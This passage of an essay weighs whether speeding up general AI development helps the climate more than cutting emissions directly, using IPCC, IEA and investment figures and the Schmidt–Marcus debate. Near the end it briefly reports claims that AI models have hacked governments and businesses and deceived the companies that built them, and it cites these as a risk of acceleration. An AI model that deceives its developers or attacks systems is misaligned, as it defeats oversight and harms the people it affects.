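Frontier models are the most capable general models at any given time, and training and running them accounts for much of the growth in data centres. David Rolnick thinks the AI that helps the climate is mostly of another kind. In Research Money's *AI tools are spurring climate action but also present a danger*, he says the growth is in "the least productive kind of AI", which has no clear climate benefits, or only ones that are "more diffuse across society". McGill News' *AI for good* lists uses of machine learning from a 2019 paper, such as estimating from satellite images how much carbon forests store, predicting supply and demand on power grids, and speeding up climate models. Rolnick warns that even these are only part of a solution.

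In slides on the US National Academies website, a speaker recommended a similar mix, with some large generative AI and "lots of small, focused AI". The speaker thought it was wrong to use language models, even smaller ones, for everything. In Joshi's count, 97% of the claimed climate benefits came from narrow tools, which fits this view.

| Benefit | What does the work now | What a stronger general model might add |
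| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling buildings with less energy | Small networks trained on one site's sensors | Cheaper installation at each new site |
| Wind, solar and weather forecasts | Models trained on past weather | Cheaper software, probably little extra accuracy |
| Avoiding contrails | A forecasting model trained on satellite images | Better flight-planning software |
| New materials | Energy-predicting networks and physics calculations | Recipes, experiment plans and analysis of results |
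| Controlling fusion plasma | Small networks trained in a simulator | Faster simulators and design work |
| Inventions nobody has thought of | Nothing | Possibly the whole invention |

The best reply to Rolnick is that general models now do much of the work of building narrow tools. A team that wants a solar forecast has to clean data, write code and keep it running, and models can already complete many software tasks that would take a person several hours. In the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues spent a lot of time working out the operating limits for each plant. A language model that could read the manuals and question the facility managers might do much of that work. If it did, more building owners could afford the system, and deployment would rise without any new discovery.

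Building a tool with AI would use very little energy. Sam Altman puts the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. Even if building the tool took as much electricity as ten million queries, that would be 3,400 kilowatt-hours, or about 1.5 tonnes of CO2 at the average power mix. A controller that cut a large building's cooling energy by 10% would quickly save more electricity than that.

But the same calculation supports Rolnick, because it implies that climate work needs only a tiny share of data centres' electricity. An optimist can answer that ordinary chatbot customers pay to train the model that then writes the solar forecasting software. That is a fair point about existing models, but a weaker reason to hurry the next one, since today's models can probably write most of this software. The case for much stronger models depends mainly on inventions that nobody has thought of yet,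 and there is almost no evidence about how likely those are.

### What would justify a different markdown?

More proofs, higher benchmark scores and longer lists of candidate materials shouldn't much change how heavily to discount promises about AI, because they are evidence about the step that is already fast. The following observations should change it.

| Observation | Evidence so far | Change to the estimate |
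| --- | --- | --- |
| A laboratory confirms new materials several times faster on projects that a general model directs than on its other projects | No published comparison | Earlier start year |
| Two-thirds of predicted compounds form, on a list fixed in advance | 8 of 34 in the Florida test | Higher chance of working |
| An AI-designed electrolyte or sorbent survives a full-length test, and a buyer orders it by the tonne | None known | Much higher chance of working |
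| Most flights that receive a contrail-avoiding plan fly it | About 9% in the American Airlines trial | Higher share deployed, for similar tools |
| New energy designs take about five years to move up one step towards the market | About ten years, at the pace the IEA has recorded since 2020 | Earlier start year |
| The end of 2030 passes with no large measured saving from existing AI tools | No measured total | Lower share deployed |

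A 30-month British trial using Google's forecasts will provide a new test of the contrail figure. Hundreds of flights will change altitude by up to 2,000 feet, according to Fortune's *Google and the UK think changing flights paths could cut down on* (2026). Results are expected around 2029. A good result would raise the estimate for narrow forecasting tools, but it wouldn't be evidence about stronger general models.

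Testing compounds could give an answer much sooner. Another laboratory could let a general model choose 30 targets and publish the list before trying to make them. This would avoid the hindsight in the Florida physicists' selection rules. If 22 of the 30 formed, the success rate would be about 72% after correcting for the small sample, compared with 25% for the Florida test as a whole.

Amodei's essay also suggests a rough deadline. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and described what might happen in the following five to ten years. If it arrives that early, and speeds up energy research nearly as much as he expects it to speed up biology, then a material or device designed by AI should be on sale and cutting emissions by the mid-2030s. If none is, forecasters should lower their estimate of the chance that AI will deliver energy breakthroughs, even if it has proved many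 theorems by then.

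## Is faster AI development a better climate bet than cutting emissions directly?

On the evidence so far, faster AI development is probably not a better climate bet than cutting emissions directly. Under mid-range assumptions, bringing AI development forward by a year would add about 0.4 GtCO2e to emissions, while one extra year's worth of wind and solar farms would avoid about 5 GtCO2e by 2050. The expected savings from faster AI would offset its added emissions if stronger AI had about a 2% chance of cutting emissions by 20 GtCO2e a year, and nobody can rule that out. Governments can both speed up AI and cut emissions directly, though the best-known argument for betting on AI treats these as alternatives.

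### Schmidt's bet

Eric Schmidt made that argument in October 2024 at an AI summit in Washington. According to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*, he listed some ways to limit the power that data centres use, such as better batteries, and said AI's needs would swamp them all. The interviewer asked whether the world could meet those needs and its climate goals too. Schmidt expected the world to miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and added: "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

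1. AI's demand for energy will outrun any savings from efficiency.
2. The world will miss its climate goals whether or not it constrains AI.
3. AI has a better chance of solving the climate problem than constraint has.
4. So the world should bet on AI and leave it unconstrained.

Schmidt didn't say how AI would solve the problem. Invezz (2024) took him to mean efficient ways of removing carbon rather than a broader commitment to restrict emissions.

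Gary Marcus replied within days in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, pointing out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. He thought the benefits were promises with no probability or date attached, while the harm followed directly from building bigger models that use more power. He also objected that Schmidt had treated several kinds of AI as one, since specialised tools might help the climate but generative AI was using most of the power. Marcus wanted independent scientists to estimate the odds and society to have a vote, because he thought a few billionaires shouldn't place such a bet for everyone.

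Part of Marcus's reply is now outdated. He doubted that language models could help because they couldn't reliably solve river-crossing puzzles, but their successors now solve open problems in mathematics. His point about Schmidt's vested interest has become stronger. Schmidt is now co-founder and chairman of Bolt, and *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business* (Blum, 2026) describes the company's plans in Texas. But a vested interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and Marcus has one too, since he built his career partly on criticising the AI industry.

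Schmidt's argument has since moved away from the climate. He told a congressional hearing in April 2025 that AI needed energy "in all forms, renewable, non-renewable, whatever", a line that Johnson (2025) used as the title of a very hostile newsletter. In a Fortune opinion article, Schmidt (2026) urged technology companies to build data centres next to their own power sources so that households don't pay for them. He wrote that energy would decide whether the United States wins the AI race, and didn't mention emissions.

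According to Jacobin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the New York Times in September 2026 that the world would use "a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years, then advised anyone who wants to turn a corner on climate change to "lean into AI". He concedes more than Schmidt did about the near term but is no clearer about the method, which he said could be solar, fission, fusion or hydro.

### Do the premises hold?

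Schmidt was largely right that the world will miss its climate goals. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) projects that by 2029 the world will have used up the carbon budget that gives an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. But extra emissions will still matter, because each tonne adds about as much warming after the target is missed as before. If anything, avoiding each tonne becomes more important, because damage tends to grow faster than temperature.

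Schmidt's claim that AI's needs will exceed every saving is true of data centres' own efficiency, since their power use keeps rising, but it is much less true of the climate. The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will double to about 0.35 billion tonnes in 2035, around 2% of emissions from electricity. Morgan Stanley's higher forecast, cited by ITPro, is that the industry will emit a total of 2.5 billion tonnes through 2030, or about 16 days of the world's current emissions. These figures support Schmidt's bet in that its direct emissions would be small, but they also mean that the world would have missed its climate goals without AI.

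The "we're not organized" argument also counts against betting on AI, because a reactor that AI designed would need permits, capital and a grid connection just as a wind farm does. The exception would be an invention so cheap that people buy it without any policy.

The third premise compares AI with the wrong alternative, a limit on data centres, which nobody expects to solve climate change. Schmidt needs to show that AI has better odds than direct mitigation, meaning emissions cuts from measures available now, such as solar, wind, efficiency, electrification and carbon pricing. Direct mitigation has its own record, which includes some failures as bad as any in AI.

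### The record of direct mitigation

In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the United Nations, concluded that measures costing $100 a tonne or less could cut global emissions to half of their 2019 level by 2030. *Cross-sectoral perspectives*, the IPCC chapter behind that claim, puts the total potential reduction at 32 to 44 GtCO2e a year, more than half of it at less than $20 a tonne. RenewEconomy lists the main cheap measures as solar and wind power, energy efficiency, protecting natural ecosystems, and cutting methane. The IPCC estimates that solar could provide 2 to 7 Gt of that reduction and wind 2.1 to 5.6 Gt.

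The IPCC's estimate, like BCG's 5 to 10%, describes what could happen, and it deserves the same suspicion. The IPCC put emissions at about 59 GtCO2e in 2019, and by 2025, with more than half of the time gone, the total had hardly changed. On the scale used for AI's promises, the IPCC's estimate is not yet due, but it would be foolish to expect it to come true.

Some of the parts have done much better than the whole. Wind and solar farms generated roughly 3,300 TWh more in 2025 than in 2019. If each megawatt-hour avoided half a tonne, which is between the average for all power and the average for coal and gas, the increase avoids about 1.7 Gt a year. That is somewhere between 13% and 40% of the IPCC's combined range for 2030, with five years left. (The comparison flatters wind and solar a little, because the IPCC measured its potential against a baseline that already included some growth.)

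Deng and colleagues estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 Gt of carbon dioxide in 2025. The figure appears to cover every clean plant running that year, including old dams and reactors, because at 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour it corresponds to about 13,000 TWh, roughly all the world's low-carbon electricity. It assumes that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the same power, so it also needs an additionality factor, a discount for reductions that would have happened anyway. But even an 80% discount would leave about 2 Gt a year avoided by power stations that already exist. Power-sector emissions fell by 0.9% in 2025, although total carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose by 0.7%.

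Forecasters have been too pessimistic about some clean technologies. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of solar costs between 2010 and 2020 from climate-policy models. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, those rates reduce costs by 23%, 46% and 80% respectively. No AI climate promise has beaten its forecast by a similar margin. Solar is the best case, however, and the same researchers found no comparable decline in the cost of nuclear power.

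Large, one-off projects have often gone badly wrong. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, gives the average cost overrun for different types of project. The last column shows how much a measure expected to cost $100 a tonne would cost after that overrun, if construction is the only cost.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | $100 a tonne becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
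| Solar power | 1% | $101 |
| Wind power | 13% | $113 |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | $175 |
| Nuclear power | 120% | $220 |

Solar and wind farms repeat one small unit thousands of times, so builders learn quickly and have few chances to make an expensive mistake. The nuclear industry hopes to copy this with small modular reactors, but has struggled. According to Heatmap, the American company NuScale spent about five years and $500 million getting its design approved, then lost its deal for a plant in Utah because of rising costs.

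Carbon capture has a worse record than nuclear power. Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues (2021) studied American projects to capture carbon dioxide from power plants and factories, and found that more than 80% had failed. At the Kemper power station in Mississippi, costs rose from about $3 billion to $7.5 billion before the owner gave up on the capture equipment and burned natural gas instead. A forecaster who lowers the odds of success for AI-designed sorbents should lower them as much for carbon capture plans.

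Governments have also missed their own targets. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 but didn't reach that amount until 2022. The IPCC said in a 2022 report that investment had to rise three- to sixfold to keep warming below 2°C, with the largest shortfall in farming and forestry (pv magazine, 2022). Annual clean-energy investment has since levelled off at $2.2 trillion.

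### What the money buys

Spending on AI is now large enough to compare with spending on clean energy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the 2026 spending plans of five companies: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI.

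| Investment | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | More than $420 billion | $720 to 740 billion |
| The same four and SpaceX | | Up to $828 billion |
| Clean energy worldwide, including grids, storage and efficiency | $2.2 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| Renewable power projects alone | | $665 billion |
| Oil, gas and coal worldwide | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

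The four companies' 2025 figures come from Andrew Beebe's article in Heatmap, and their 2026 figures come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The energy figures come from the IEA's *Global energy investment set to rise to $3.3 trillion in 2025* (2025) and *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026).

Five companies plan to spend more than the whole world spends on new renewable power. The comparison is loose, because the companies' totals include much that isn't AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion total in the third quarter, and SpaceX's total includes rockets. The two figures also overlap, because some of the money for data centres goes to wind farms and grid equipment.

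At a stated price per tonne, $828 billion would buy the following amounts.

| Price per tonne | Emissions cut for $828 billion |
| --- | --- |
| $20, the limit for more than half of the IPCC's potential | 41 GtCO2e |
| $100, the IPCC's upper limit | 8.3 GtCO2e |
| $200, what Gates said he pays to offset his own emissions | 4.1 GtCO2e |

Nobody could buy 41 Gt of cuts at $20 a tonne in one year, since that is nearly all of the IPCC's estimated potential at any price. The prices are also net costs over a measure's lifetime compared with a reference technology, according to the notes to *Figure SPM.7*, rather than what a builder pays up front. A solar farm, for example, needs a lot of capital and then earns most or all of it back by selling electricity.

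Actual spending gives a more solid figure. Wind and solar output grew by roughly 800 TWh in 2025, which avoids 0.4 Gt a year at half a tonne per megawatt-hour, or 10 Gt over 25 years. If a similar increase costs about $665 billion, the capital cost is $67 a tonne before any income from the electricity. Including all of this year's grid spending, about $550 billion, would raise it to $122, though grids do much more than connect wind and solar farms. Savings on fuel imports offset some of the cost. Clean energy, electrification and efficiency saved the five largest fuel-importing regions about $260 billion in 2025, according to Down To Earth.

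It would be unfair to do the same sum for AI by dividing $828 billion by the tonnes it might save, because Amazon isn't building data centres to cut emissions. If customers pay for them, any climate benefit is free. The spending comparison shows how much a society can build quickly when investors expect a return, not that AI is an expensive way to cut emissions.

### Would the money go to the climate otherwise?

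Defenders of AI spending are mostly right that private investors would not otherwise put this money into mitigation. If Meta cancelled a data centre, its shareholders would want buybacks or another product, not spending on heat pumps. But AI and clean energy also compete for resources whose supply can't grow quickly, even with more money.

Orders for gas-fired power plants reached 130 GW in 2025, the most in 25 years, according to *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power* (Gabbatiss, 2026). Investment in American gas power tripled, and the IEA expects the United States to overtake China in spending on fossil-fuel power plants this year. Demand from the United States and the Middle East now limits the gas turbines available to other countries. The shortage could raise or lower emissions in those countries, which may keep old coal plants running or build solar panels and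 batteries instead.

Grid connections are scarce too. Data centres account for half of the expected growth in American electricity demand to 2030, and many developers are building their own gas plants to avoid the queue. Solar and wind farms need the same transformers and engineers. Capital may also become scarce. Four of the five big spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they invested more than their operations brought in. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that more borrowing by technology companies could raise the cost of capital for everyone else. Renewables would suffer more than most, because nearly all of their cost is upfront.

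Optimists think the same demand could help. Bertelsen (2026) wrote *The Optimist's Case on AI and Climate* for the Climate Leadership Council, an American policy group. He calls it "indisputable" that American power stations will emit more over the next few years than they would have without AI. But he thinks AI companies can help clean power as the space programme helped solar panels, by paying a premium for a technology before anyone else wants it. Private companies have contracted nearly 100 GW of clean capacity in the United States since 2022, mostly for four technology firms. Google has agreed to buy power from a gas plant in Illinois that is meant to capture 90% of its carbon dioxide. Bertelsen says carbon capture had stalled for decades because it had no customer.

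Ted Nordhaus makes a similar case in the Breakthrough Journal. He argues that fast-growing electricity demand came before America's nuclear boom in the 1960s and 70s, and before the rapid spread of solar, wind and batteries in China and India. This is a fair reading of history, but emissions from electricity also rose a great deal in China and India during those years, because growth created a market for coal as well as clean power.

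The two camps interpret the restart of the Three Mile Island reactor, since renamed Crane, differently. Marcus listed Microsoft's plan to buy its entire output as a sign of how much power AI would consume, while Bertelsen lists the deal among AI's benefits. If Microsoft would have built the data centres anyway and run them on gas, the restart avoids perhaps 2.6 million tonnes of emissions a year. If the data centres exist only because of the AI boom, the reactor covers new demand, and emissions will fall only if it outlasts that demand or the deal makes the next restart cheaper.

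In 2022, US government forecasters expected the country to generate 3,971 TWh of electricity in 2025. It generated 4,522 TWh, and Bertelsen's own figures suggest that most of the difference came from gas. Forecasts of demand can also be too high. McKibben, in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, recalls an earlier scare that led companies to build hundreds of power plants nobody needed. If that happens again, the spare plants will mostly burn gas.

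### What a one-year speed-up is worth

Capability acceleration means developing more powerful general AI sooner than would otherwise happen. People who defend it on climate grounds tend to count everything that AI might ever save. But if the technology is coming anyway, acceleration only brings it forward, and only the extra time counts:

value of a one-year speed-up = one year of the marked-down saving − the extra emissions caused by being a year ahead

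If an AI-designed technology starts saving emissions in 2034 instead of 2035, the world gets 16 years of savings by 2050 instead of 15. The worked example in the section on markdowns gives a range for the extra year's saving, with 0.15 GtCO2e in the middle.

Faster AI development would also bring AI's own emissions forward. If data centres emit about 0.18 Gt a year now and 0.35 Gt in 2035, running a year ahead replaces a year at today's level with one at the 2035 level, adding 0.17 Gt. Emissions from making the chips and buildings could double that. Oil and gas companies would also get better tools a year earlier. The Alpine study estimated the effect at 0.47 to 1.8 Gt a year, and the middle column below keeps a fifth of the midpoint. That is an 80% reduction, compared with 97% for climate promises, because the tools already work and oil companies are already buying them. All the inputs are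 judgements that a reader can replace.

| GtCO2e | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saving brought forward by a year | 0.0045 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Extra emissions from data centres | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.17 |
| Extra emissions from cheaper oil and gas | −1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| **Net effect of a one-year speed-up** | **−2.1** | **−0.4** | **+1.3** |

The middle result is a small loss, but whether the bet produces a gain or a loss depends on the assumptions. The estimated saving may be too high, because much of it comes from narrow tools that a stronger general model would barely speed up. The data-centre figure could also be too high, since grids will be cleaner by the time most savings arrive. The table also leaves out economic growth. If emissions rose in proportion to the IEA's estimate of the extra energy demand from AI-driven growth, one year of it would add 0.4 to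 1.5 Gt, and the top of that range would cancel even the optimistic gain.

Direct mitigation looks better by the same method. Suppose governments got the world to build an extra year's worth of wind and solar farms in 2027. These farms would avoid 0.4 Gt of emissions a year, or 9 Gt by 2050. The technology certainly works, but some of the farms would displace other clean power, and cheaper electricity would cause some rebound. If 70% of the saving is additional and 80% of that is left after rebound, about 5 Gt remains. The extra farms would cost hundreds of billions of dollars up front, an expense governments wouldn't face with the speed-up, although selling the electricity would repay most of it.

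A small chance of an enormous success could still change the result. The threshold is easy to work out:

chance needed = net loss in the middle case / size of the breakthrough's yearly saving

| Yearly saving from the breakthrough, after markdown | Chance at which a one-year speed-up breaks even |
| --- | --- |
| 1 GtCO2e | 39% |
| 5 GtCO2e | 8% |
| 20 GtCO2e | 2% |

On the pessimistic assumptions, the 20 Gt breakthrough would need an 11% chance of happening, or about 28% to match the extra wind and solar farms. These percentages must refer to a breakthrough that depends on stronger general AI, since speeding up that AI wouldn't bring forward any other kind.

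Still, 2% is small enough that someone who thinks AI will soon outdo every human scientist could reasonably believe it. That person has a coherent but small climate case for accelerating AI. A breakthrough of that size, if it were certain to arrive one year early, would avoid 20 GtCO2e and about 0.009°C of warming.

The calculation leaves out the risks of AI itself. Faster development gives researchers less time to learn how to control more capable models. Jacobin cites reports that models have already hacked governments and businesses and deceived the companies that built them, and some researchers fear far worse, including human extinction. Anyone who thinks that speeding up AI by a year raises the chance of a global catastrophe by even a tenth of a percentage point should hesitate to accept that risk for 0.009°C less warming. The calculation also leaves out other benefits of acceleration,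 such as earlier medicines. These may be much larger than the climate benefit and would be a stronger argument for acceleration.

### Doing both

Bertelsen argues that if the United States doesn't build data centres, other countries will, often on grids that burn more coal. If he is right, slowing AI development in one country would cut emissions by less than it seems to, and would also delay AI's climate benefits by less.

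A carbon price would partly avoid this, because it affects what powers a data centre rather than whether a company builds it. At $50 a tonne, data centres' present emissions from electricity would cost the industry about $10 billion a year, or little more than 1% of what the five big spenders plan to invest in 2026. That would hardly slow AI, but it would add about $20 to the cost of each megawatt-hour from an efficient gas plant, which is often enough to make a cleaner source cheaper. Schmidt expected large power bills to push companies towards efficiency, so he already accepts that higher energy costs change what companies do.

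John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk, who recommend a carbon price, told MIT Sloan that it would also focus more AI research on climate solutions, since a sorbent or a better battery is worth more when emissions cost money. They said it would limit the rebound from AI-driven growth too, by making cleaner ways of spending the extra income cheaper than dirtier ones. They think the world can stay below 2°C of warming even as AI transforms it, given strong policies across the economy. The IPCC's evidence on carbon pricing is more mixed. Existing prices have helped to bring in cheap measures but have done less to bring in expensive ones, so new technologies would probably need other support.

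Schmidt's objection also applies here, because a world that isn't organised to hit its targets may not be organised to price carbon either. Rules for data centres alone need much less organisation. In March 2026, American technology executives signed a White House pledge not to raise consumers' energy prices, and Anthropic had already committed to pay for all the grid upgrades its sites require. Technology companies could make a similar promise to add as much new clean power as they use in each hour.

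Marcus suggested moving some of the money from chatbots to specialised AI for the climate. One per cent of the five companies' planned spending would be about $8 billion, which would pay for many laboratory tests of predicted materials. Funders could require each project to cost no more per tonne than direct mitigation. If direct mitigation costs $100 a tonne, a $10 million contrail-avoidance programme would have to save 100,000 tonnes of CO2e. Each American Airlines flight that followed its avoidance plan saved about 8 tonnes, so the programme would need about 12,500 such flights. A large airline that made avoidance the default could reach that number within a few years.
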